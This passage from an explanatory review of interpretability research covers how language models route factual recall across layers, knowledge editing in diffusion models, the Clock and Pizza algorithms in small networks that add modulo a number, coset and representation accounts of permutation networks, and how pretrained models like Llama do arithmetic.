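In this example, a jump to layer 5 failed but one to layer 4 worked, and the next jump went from layer 4 to layer 8.

The models finished processing the subject early, on average around layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen. Most paths used several layers, so no single layer retrieved the fact. In Qwen, 78.6% of paths skipped at least one layer, compared with only 33.1% in Llama, so the "non-contiguous" in the title describes a minority of Llama's paths.

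Hochman and colleagues then continued the search past the point where the subject was normally ready. They found a second path that was enough to recall the fact in 80.1% of cases in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These paths were longer and ended much deeper, around layers 14 and 18. For about a third of the prompts, the early part of one path also worked with the later part of the other.

They suggest this explains why tracing does not predict where edits work. If recall takes several transformations of the subject's vectors, an edit can succeed by changing any step the computation needs, even in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This fits ROME's high success across most of GPT-J. But the experiments replaced activations rather than editing weights, so they did not test the explanation directly. A direct test would edit each fact on and off its path and compare the results.

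Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the model may use the alternative paths only when an intervention forces it to, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small. The depth of the paths also depended on the method. When the researchers filled skipped layers with Merkel's own earlier vectors instead of those for Gates, the alternative paths in Llama ended around layer 18. And because each step is a whole layer, the search does not show whether attention or the MLP produced the effect.

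### The same site in diffusion models

Most of this evidence comes from models that generate text from left to right. In these models, the last subject token is special because it is the first position that has access to the whole name. Masked diffusion language models instead start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, and every token can attend to every other one.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and compared them with two left-to-right models of similar size. In all four, the main site was the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token. Dream started from the weights of the left-to-right model Qwen2.5, so it could have inherited the site. LLaDA's result is more informative because its developers trained it from scratch.

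The effects were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts that both kinds of model predicted with similar confidence. Both kinds therefore seem to recall facts in the same location, but diffusion models may distribute recall more widely.

The balance between MLPs and attention is less settled. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLPs matter most in GPT-type models, while facts in Qwen-based models depend more on attention. Park and Jo also saw an early contribution from attention in Qwen2.5 and Dream, but found that the MLP site was the main one in both.

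Edits to the diffusion models also worked best at the last subject token. The best layers to edit overlapped with those identified by tracing but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing edits directly, an approach that Hase and colleagues' results support.

Despite the shared location, edits with longer answers failed much more often in the diffusion models. To change Lionel Messi's team to "Inter Miami", the method optimized the edit with both words blank. Once the model filled in one word, it had to predict the other from a half-completed answer, which the edit had not been optimized for. Including these half-completed answers in the optimization restored much of the performance. CounterFact, the standard test, would have hidden the problem because about 98% of its target answers are a single token for LLaDA.

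## Reverse-engineering small networks that add

A researcher who traces a fact through a language model has no complete description of the model to check the result against. Small networks trained on one task are easier to check. A network that only adds numbers below 113, for example, faces just 12,769 possible questions, so researchers can test every one and inspect every weight. Even so, they have disagreed about how such networks work. (How language models do arithmetic is a separate question.)

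### The Clock algorithm

Modular addition wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2 because 14 is 2 more than 12. The number at which counting starts again, here 12, is the modulus.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all of these correctly but failed on the other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it quickly learned to answer nearly all of those too. Researchers call this late, sudden success "grokking".

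From the weights and activations, the team concluded that the network turns addition into rotation. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 would work like this:

1. Place each number on a circle. One hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°.
2. Add the angles. 240° + 180° = 420°, which is the same direction as 60°.
3. Give each candidate answer a logit that is higher the closer its angle is to the total. The answer 2 is at exactly 60°, so it wins.

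The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so the second step uses identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

For numbers a and b, the logit of a candidate c is

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c)), with w = 2πk/n

Here n is the modulus, and the frequency k is the number of times the numbers from 0 to n − 1 wind around the circle. A position on such a circle is a Fourier feature.

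When the modulus is large, one circle barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. With n = 113 and k = 1, the correct answer gets a logit of 1 and an answer that is off by one gets 0.998. The network used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added their logits. If all five count equally, the correct answer gets 5 and an answer that is off by one gets about −2.

Nanda and colleagues called this method Fourier multiplication. It is now better known as the Clock.

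### Evidence for the Clock

The team had four kinds of evidence. The vectors that represent the numbers had sizeable components at only six of 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of these. The output stage read ten directions from the MLP, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies, and the predicted function of a + b explained 93–98% of the variance along each direction. Of the 512 neurons, 433 could each be approximated well with waves of a single frequency.

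The fourth kind of evidence came from interventions. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. In a demanding test, the team replaced the logits with the Clock formula, fitting only one weight per frequency, so that only the formula could produce the answer. The formula explained 95% of the variance in the original logits, and the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

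The team also measured how well the network did at each stage of training when limited to the five frequencies. The mechanism formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 training passes, while test performance barely changed. Test accuracy jumped suddenly only afterwards, as weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the memorized answers.

Removing frequencies shows that the network depends on its circles, but not how it uses them, because a different algorithm that used the same circles would fail in the same way.

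### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found such an algorithm in similar networks that added modulo 59. It averages the two points instead of adding their angles:

1. Place each number on a circle, as before.
2. Find the midpoint between them. For 8 (at 240°) and 6 (at 180°), it lies inside the circle in the direction of 210°.
3. Find the line through the centre on which the midpoint lies. Every pair with the same sum has its midpoint on the same line. The line for 2 runs from 30° to 210°.

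The name refers to the regions around these lines, which resemble slices of pizza.

To treat both ends of a line alike, the network has to double the angle. Doubling 30° gives 60°, and doubling 210° gives 420°, which is the same direction. The network can do this approximately because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two neurons can compute an absolute value. The Clock, by contrast, has to multiply information about a by information about b.

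The Pizza's logit has an extra factor:

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This factor shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. The table shows the logit of the correct answer, 2, for four sums on a 12-hour clock:

| Sum | Angle between the numbers | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 60° | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 120° | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 | 180° | 1 | 0 |

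The Pizza fails on 10 + 4 because the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 11 and 5 is also the centre, so the network cannot tell the two pairs apart, even though 10 + 4 gives 2 and 11 + 5 gives 4.

With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak logits. Using several circles with different frequencies helps, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, it answered 32.8% of sums correctly. Accuracy rose to 91.4% with three circles, and to 100% with three more on which formerly opposite points were close together. A Clock network needed only three circles to answer every sum correctly.

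### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers. Model A had constant attention, which gives every position the same weight, and Model B had ordinary attention. Both answered every sum correctly and represented the numbers as points on circles.

One test slightly moves the vectors for a and b, one at a time, and compares the effects on a logit. In the Pizza the two effects are the same, because only the midpoint of the vectors matters. In the Clock they usually differ, because the effect of moving one vector depends on the other. The similarity was 99.37% in Model A and 33.36% in Model B. Constant attention treats the two numbers alike, so part of Model A's symmetry probably comes from its design.

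The logits are stronger evidence. In Model A, but not in Model B, the correct answer's logit depended heavily on the distance between the two numbers, as the Pizza formula predicts. Zhong and colleagues also isolated three circles in Model A and compared the resulting logits with both formulas. The Clock formula explained about 75% of the variance and the Pizza formula about 99%.

A figure of 75% might seem high for the wrong algorithm, but the two formulas differ only by the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. This factor averages 2/π, and its square averages 1/2. The best-fitting Clock formula therefore explains

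(2/π)² ÷ (1/2) ≈ 0.81

of the variance in perfect Pizza logits. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports the same figure from artificial data, both for the Clock's waves fitted to Pizza logits and for the Pizza's fitted to Clock logits. A researcher who tried only the Clock could thus explain 81% of a Pizza network's output, slightly more than the 60–80% that Barez and colleagues consider typical for a circuit. Nanda and colleagues' 95% is above this ceiling, so the logits of their network cannot have followed the Pizza formula.

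### What determines the algorithm

To see when networks switch between the two, Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary and constant attention in varying proportions:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

Here M contains a head's ordinary attention weights, J is all ones, and α runs from 0 to 1. Networks with a high α mostly learned the Clock and those with a low α mostly learned the Pizza, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed a higher α to learn the Clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention, which the Clock can use for multiplication. Some networks near the boundary may combine the two algorithms, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

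The comparison also leaves out many networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy passed the team's test for circular embeddings, and only 6–12% of those with two to four layers did. In others, the embeddings of the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve. The test was strict and might reject a network whose main components blend two frequencies, so these figures do not show that most networks work without Fourier features.

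Both algorithms depend on circles, but why circles form is a separate question. A network with 97 possible answers could keep them as far apart as possible by spreading them over 96 dimensions. In their theoretical study *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue that training favors a circle because it needs only two dimensions. The 96-dimensional arrangement lowers the loss by a bounded amount, while its weight penalty grows with the number of answers. They propose that the output weights first settle on a circle, then training pulls the vectors for the input numbers into the same plane, and weight decay shrinks whatever lies outside it. Part of the proof assumes that the output weights already lie in a plane, so it explains why they form a circle there better than why they end up in a plane.

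Zhong and colleagues' result was a problem for the universality hypothesis, the idea that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. If changing the attention can change which algorithm a network learns for a task this simple, researchers may learn little about one network by analyzing another.

### Merging the Clock and the Pizza

Two later papers argued that the algorithms have more in common than this suggests. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits one modular problem into several smaller ones. If the answer to a sum modulo 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is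 on both lists. Each list is a coset, here meaning a set of numbers that differ by multiples of a fixed number.

The theorem does not apply directly to 59 or 113, which are prime, so McCracken and colleagues introduced approximate cosets. In a network that adds modulo 66, a neuron with frequency 11 repeats every six numbers and responds identically to 0, 6, 12 and so on. Modulo 67, the same frequency repeats about every 6.09 numbers. If the neuron's wave is 1 at 0, it is 0.996 at 6, 0.98 at 12 and 0.59 at 60. The neuron responds almost identically to nearby members of the sequence 0, 6, 12 and so on, and the numbers on which it is active form an approximate coset.

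Neurons of one frequency therefore narrow the answer down to a group of candidates, and combining several frequencies leaves one clear winner. McCracken and colleagues proved that few frequencies are enough. If a network uses m frequencies chosen at random, the correct logit leads every other by more than δm with a probability of at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

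With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, a modulus of 59 needs four frequencies and a modulus of 59,000 needs only nine.

The team tested this account on networks with one to four layers, including Clock and Pizza transformers. Replacing first-layer neurons with simple waves usually left accuracy at 100%. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, and networks that added modulo 66 favoured frequencies that give exact cosets. Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned vectors for the numbers were the one clear exception. They used all the possible frequencies, about n/2 for modulus n, and the team could not explain why.

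In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (December 2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues compared the values that enter the first hidden layer's neurons. They proved that if these neurons respond to each number with a simple wave, the values for one frequency should form one of two shapes. If each neuron's response peaks at the same number for a as for b, the values fill a disc, like the midpoints in the Pizza. If the two peaks are independent, the values lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which records both angles separately. The disc is a flat projection of the torus.

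Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that, across hundreds of networks, those with ordinary attention and those with constant attention both formed discs. The Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published also formed a disc, with two dimensions explaining more than 99% of the variance. A network that received the two numbers side by side, without attention, formed a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

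That conclusion is about the first hidden layer, while Zhong and colleagues tested logits and gradients. A network can begin with midpoints and still produce logits like the Clock's if later steps and the combination of several circles even out the effect of distance. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, which added modulo 31, produced Clock-like logits. They scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on a scale where Zhong and colleagues' Clock network scored 0.85 and their Pizza network 0.17. Adding the Pizza formula explained at most another 0.12% of the variance, compared with 19% for artificial Pizza logits. The Clock therefore still describes what some networks compute, even if it is wrong about what their first layer does.

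### Does merging rescue the single explanation?

McCracken and colleagues compare their account, the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, to a general search procedure that programmers can write in several ways. In this sense it restores a single explanation, but a less detailed one. The Clock and the Pizza make opposite predictions about 10 + 4 on a single 12-hour circle, where the two numbers sit opposite each other. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem covers both, so it does not predict whether a network will have trouble adding opposite numbers. The Bayesian account of in-context learning has a similar weakness.

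The template rules out some mechanisms, such as a network that needs every possible frequency, so networks without learned vectors are a partial exception to it. But several mechanisms still fit. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that three constructions, built from different combinations of cosine and square waves, all reach perfect accuracy as the network gets wider. We can't tell from accuracy and a shared template which of these a trained network uses.

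The account of discs and tori is more specific, because a clean circle in a network's first layer would contradict it. It is also less of a merger than it seems, because it replaces the Clock with the Pizza's midpoints in the first layer of transformers.

An explanation can be extended to a new task without becoming vaguer. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the Clock to multiplication modulo a prime. Earlier studies had found networks using all frequencies at once on this task, which suggested a different and less orderly algorithm. According to the paper, the researchers had looked for the wrong kind of wave. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7. When the paper ordered the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remained, showing that the network was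 running a Clock on the exponents. The extended explanation remains specific because it identifies the ordering in which a few frequencies should be enough.

### Groups and cosets

A similar dispute arose over networks that combine permutations, or rearrangements. Both tasks involve combining members of a group, which is a set where combining any two members gives a member of the set. One member changes nothing, every member has an inverse that undoes it, and the placement of brackets in a longer combination doesn't affect the result. In addition modulo 12, 0 changes nothing and the inverse of 8 is 4.

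Three cards in the order ABC can be rearranged in six ways, which also form a group if "combining" means doing one rearrangement after another. Unlike addition, the order matters. We can sort the six by where they send card A:

| Card A ends up in | Resulting orders |
|---|---|
| Place 1 | ABC, ACB |
| Place 2 | BAC, CAB |
| Place 3 | BCA, CBA |

The first row is a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one, because combining rearrangements that leave A in place never moves A. All three rows are cosets of this subgroup. A coset is the set of rearrangements we get by following each member of the subgroup with the same fixed rearrangement.

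Another subgroup consists of the even permutations, which can be made with an even number of swaps. The odd permutations form its other coset. Combining two permutations of the same kind gives an even one, and combining two of different kinds gives an odd one, just as when adding even and odd numbers.

### Representations or cosets?

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to combine two of the 120 permutations of five objects. They proposed a generalization of the Clock that relies on representations. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each member a of a group, so that multiplying the matrices gives the same result as combining the members. In this account, the network has three steps:

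1. Turn the inputs a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Give each candidate c a logit equal to the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab) × ρ(c⁻¹).

If c is correct, c⁻¹ undoes ab and the trace is as large as possible. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is twice the Clock's logit. For the representation that contributed most in the main network, the trace is the number of objects returned to their original positions, minus one, which is 4 for the right answer and at most 2 for any other.

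The evidence was similar to that for the Clock. In the main network, the traces of two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and using only those traces lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the component for ρ(ab) in the larger representation raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, worse than guessing. Across seven groups and two architectures, the team found that networks used the same algorithm but different representations, even when they differed only in random seed. The team called this weak universality, meaning that networks share principles but not the exact features or circuits.

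*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with the same architecture and reached a different conclusion. In most neurons, the contribution from each permutation took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup.

In the three-card example, such a neuron can detect whether two rearrangements together move card A to place 3. The first rearrangement contributes 2, 0 or −2, depending on whether it sends A to place 1, 2 or 3. The second contributes −2, 0 or 2, depending on whether the card it moves to place 3 comes from place 1, 2 or 3. The total is zero only if the first rearrangement puts A where the second will pick it up, so any other total means that A does not end up in place 3. The neuron also turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect those. With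 five cards, 25 combinations of card and place are enough to identify every permutation.

Stander and colleagues ablated every neuron that did not fit the pattern, and accuracy was unchanged in 126 of 128 networks. They predicted that reversing the sign of one input's contribution would stop the values from cancelling, and accuracy fell to 0%. Reversing both signs should make no difference, and accuracy stayed at 100%. They also made each neuron respond to the size of its total regardless of sign, which should remove its need for a partner, and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

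Both explanations predict much the same logits. The number of objects that ab × c⁻¹ returns to their places equals the number that ab and c send to the same place, and each of those objects corresponds to a coset that ab and c share. The match that Chughtai and colleagues found between logits and traces therefore supports the coset explanation equally well. The two teams disagreed directly about the multiplication step. Chughtai and colleagues reported recovering the product matrices from the network's activations, while Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest representation, which records only whether a permutation is even or odd.

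### Turning explanations into proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. Each neuron's weights are built from a pair of points in a set that every rearrangement's matrix maps onto itself. For three cards, one such set is the corners of an equilateral triangle, because each rearrangement of the cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the triangle. For permutations of five objects, the simplest such set is five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

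This explains both earlier observations. The weights come from the entries of a representation's matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. They are also constant on cosets, because all the rearrangements that send a given corner to the same place form a coset.

The merged account also explains why networks studied by Chughtai and colleagues learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The smallest set of points for the common one has five members, so a complete circuit needs 5² = 25 neurons. The rarer one needs at least ten points and therefore at least 100 neurons. Unlike the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, the merged account combines two explanations and predicts more than either.

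To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues used each one to try to prove a minimum accuracy for a trained network:

1. Build an idealized network that works exactly as the explanation describes.
2. Calculate how far the correct answer leads in the idealized network.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's errors could reduce that lead.
4. Count the pairs of inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction. The real network must get these right.

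If the correct answer leads by 10 and the errors can reduce that lead by at most 4, the proof counts that pair as correct. It doesn't count the pair if the errors could reduce the lead by 12, even if the network answers correctly.

Testing all 14,400 pairs of permutations gives the exact accuracy without any understanding, so a useful explanation has to produce its guarantee faster. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and obtained these averages:

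| Basis of the proof | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Testing every pair | 100% |
| Cosets | 0% |
| Sets of points, all networks | 50.4% |
| Sets of points, the 55 networks without known deviations | 91.7% |

Testing every pair took 2.20 seconds on average, and the proofs based on sets of points took 0.75 seconds. The representation account gave no useful bound either, because it doesn't explain how the neurons multiply matrices, and a faster proof would require that explanation.

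Ablating part of a network may have the effect an explanation predicts, but other explanations may predict the same effect. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have worked by cosets alone, and got results in the same direction. A proof is a stricter test because it must hold for every possibility the explanation leaves open. For instance, the coset account specifies when a neuron's inputs cancel, but not how large their sum is otherwise. If that sum could be close to zero for a wrong answer, the proof cannot guarantee that the network gives the right answer.

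A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one. The coset account's 0% result does not mean that its observations are false, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions about it may have been stricter than necessary. McCracken and colleagues nevertheless describe the coset work as refuting the claim that representations are universal. Wu and colleagues' merger of the accounts suggests instead that each team had correctly described part of the same weights.

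The failures also exposed gaps in Wu and colleagues' explanation. In 45 of the 100 networks, some expected neurons were missing or did not line up with the others, and the guaranteed accuracy was zero. All 100 networks had the patterns that the two earlier teams had reported, so those patterns alone would not have distinguished these 45 from the other 55.

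## Arithmetic inside pretrained language models

The small networks that learned the Clock and the Pizza were trained only on addition that wraps around at 59 or 113. A language model learns arithmetic while learning to predict text, where most addition is the ordinary kind. It could memorize answers, learn an algorithm like the small networks did, or do something else. Two well-known studies of similar models reached different conclusions. One found a collection of rough rules and no algorithm, and the other found the Clock.

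### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues studied four pretrained models, including Llama 3 8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They chose numbers small enough to fit in one token each and kept only the prompts the model answered correctly. To find the circuit, they patched in activations from prompts with different answers, such as "21 + 17 =".

A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, where MLPs in the middle and late layers produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, a probe could decode the answer at the last token from layer 16 onwards.

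The circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four basic operations. Faithfulness is based on the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit, not on the share of questions answered correctly. If the right answer is 158 and a circuit gives it a logit of 19 but gives a wrong answer a logit of 20, the circuit gets the question wrong but still scores 0.95 before the adjustment for the fully ablated model.

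About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness, and many of them responded to simple numerical patterns. One neuron in layer 24 was most active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of numbers in that range. No such neuron can produce 158 alone, but several can do it together, as in this simplified example with invented values:

| Rule that fits "226 − 68 =" | 158 | 157 | 168 | 258 |
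|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Result is even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total added to the logit | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules contribute independently and in no particular order. To measure how common such neurons were, they inspected neurons to list the types of rules, then used a program to compare the prompts that activated each neuron most with the prompts that fit each rule. Requiring an overlap of at least 60%, they matched 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation to at least one rule. Some matches could be accidental because there were so many possible ranges, remainders and digit patterns to try, so the labels needed a causal test.

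The team ran two tests. In the first, they switched off every neuron of one rule type. Accuracy on questions that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, a larger drop than on other questions. In the second, they switched off, for each question, neurons from all the rules that fitted it. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not fit. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The second test is stronger evidence because the labels correctly predicted which neurons would matter for a particular question. It also explains why accuracy fell only partway in the first test, since the other rules that fit a question still support the right answer.

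Questions the model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. But the matching neurons added slightly less in total to the right answer's logit on the questions it got wrong. Snapshots of Pythia-6.9B during training showed the rules building up gradually, with no sign that they replaced an earlier mechanism.

### Numbers on a helix

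In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) concluded that models do use an algorithm to add. Zhou and colleagues had found in 2024 that a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on arithmetic relied on Fourier features for addition, and had preliminary evidence of similar features in larger models. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for Fourier features in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

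The models' vectors for numbers varied with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and also changed roughly in a straight line as the numbers got larger. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the vector for a number a as

h(a) = C × B(a)

where C is a fitted matrix and B(a) lists a itself along with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They included 100 partly because it stood out in the data and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

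The angles for 36 + 59 show why a model might use several circles:

| | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0° | 72° | 216° | 129.6° |
| 59 | 180° | 288° | 324° | 212.4° |
| 95 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 342° |

On every circle, adding the angles for 36 and 59 gives the angle for 95, after subtracting 360° where necessary. The circle with period 10 determines the last digit, but 85 and 95 have the same angle on it. On the circle with period 100, those two are 36° apart, but 94 and 95 are only 3.6° apart.

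To test whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with a different first number, then replaced that number's vector with one for the original number. In GPT-J, patching in the real vector raised the logit of the original sum's answer by 8.34. The fitted helix raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial curve with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. This is good evidence that the helix captures most of the information about a number that the model needs for addition. The helix worked less well for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the vectors probably have other structure that matters for those tasks.

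A helix for the sum also appeared at the last token. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, bring the helices for the two numbers to that token. MLPs in layers 14–18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19–27 turn it into an answer. When the researchers replaced the inputs to the most important neurons with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values.

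Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices for the two numbers being added and for their sum, but could not isolate the central step between them, in which the Clock multiplies sines and cosines. That multiplication distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza, so the evidence for circles is considerably better than the evidence for the Clock. The two researchers also found that the helix for the sum explained less in Llama than in the other two models, and suggested that the Clock could be one of several methods working together.

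Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku combines methods to add numbers. For 36 + 59, one path through the model estimates that the answer is near 92, while another uses the last digits to work out that it ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) treat the paths as parts of one computation because neither can give the answer alone. The Anthropic team traced these paths in a simplified reconstruction of the model, which matches the original only approximately.

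### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 into February. This ruled out the natural guess that the model moves halfway round a circle of months. Earlier research had suggested that guess by finding that language models represent the months on a circle, and small networks do modular addition on circles.

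They compared questions about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock with ordinary sums of numbers up to 100. To find where the model combines its two inputs, they first searched the residual stream for a small set of directions that carried each input, so that patching those directions would change, for instance, the starting month but not the number of months to add. At the last token of the question, they could swap either input separately just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after it, they could no longer do this reliably, but they could swap the result. The pattern was similar for all four tasks, though they could isolate the inputs less cleanly in ordinary addition.

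Two patching experiments showed what kind of result the model had computed:

- **From sums to months.** The researchers copied the relevant part of the model's state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, with the expectation that the model would answer "February" whatever the question had been. Such patches gave the predicted month about as often as the model answers month questions correctly in normal use.
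- **From months to sums.** They copied the state from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum. The model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60% of such patches gave the predicted number or that number plus 100, and none made the model more likely to name a month.

The second experiment is hard to reconcile with a circle of months, because 14 and 2 are the same point on a circle with 12 positions. Patching also distinguished questions that added up to 9 from those that added up to 21, even though the answer to both is September. At this stage the model has not yet reduced the sum to a month.

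Llama sometimes fails to convert the sum into the correct month. It tends to get "twenty months after October" wrong, for example. On month questions that it answered incorrectly, patching still revealed the correct sum 63% of the time, so many of its errors come from the conversion rather than the addition.

Probes detected a circle of months at the word "August" throughout the layers. At the end of the question, they detected a circle for the answer starting around layers 22–25, but not in layer 18, where the addition takes place. The model therefore represents months on a circle but does not use that circle to add them.

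The model does use other circles. Probes trained on ordinary sums found features with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. The researchers could also use these features to change the model's answers on calendar tasks. For instance, changing the sum behind "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. But they had to make the features ten times stronger than normal, which suggests that other parts of the model also influence the answer.

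Most of the addition in layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, or 0.2% of the MLP's neurons. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. The calendar tasks rely on subsets of the same 28, such as 16 neurons for months and 15 for weekdays.

The 28 neurons form one cluster per period. Each neuron in a cluster pushes the state in its own direction on the circle, with a strength that depends on the inputs, and the pushes add up to a vector at the correct angle. The cluster for period 2 has only two neurons, and without them the model gave more probability to answers one step away from the correct one.

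These neurons may also perform part of the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of its input. On the calendar tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons take the starting point from one reading and the number to add from the other, so their output is a product of the two, as the Clock requires. On ordinary sums, though, both readings mix the two numbers, and the neurons in GPT-J, the model Kantamneni and Tegmark studied most closely, don't multiply readings this way.

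The model's answers already contained a warning against the natural guess. Moving around a circle should be no harder when the answer passes December, but Llama did much worse when the sum ran past the end of the cycle:

| Task | Sum stays within the cycle | Sum runs past the end |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 100% | 60.6% |

Questions in the last column also involve larger numbers on average, which may account for some of the gap.

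Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator*, a plain-language account of the finding, describes the intermediate step of ordinary addition as an efficient reuse of machinery. The evidence covers only one model and questions that count forwards, and Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model turns 14 into February. Weekdays fit the account least well. The patching results made sense only if Monday counted as 5, while changing the Fourier features worked best if Saturday counted as 0. The team said they do not understand how Llama numbers the days.

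### Are heuristics and Fourier features rivals?

A rule and a wave can describe the same neuron. A neuron that is active when a sum is 4, 14, 24 and so on follows the rule "the result ends in 4" and also has a period of 10. A neuron that is active for even results has a period of 2. For sums below 100, a neuron that responds to results between 40 and 60 looks much like the peak of a wave with a period of 100. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku also fit both descriptions, since "near 92" is a range and "ends in 5" is a remainder.

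In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) counted how often each kind of rule occurs. They applied Nikankin and colleagues' method to neurons that Llama 3 8B uses for addition in several question formats. For ordinary sums, they assigned the neurons about 2,300 labels, and one neuron could have several. Roughly 45% of the labels were digit patterns, 28% remainders and 27% ranges. Remainders are periodic by definition, and a pattern in the last digit repeats every 10 numbers and one in the tens digit every 100. A large part of the bag of heuristics could therefore be Fourier features described in different terms.

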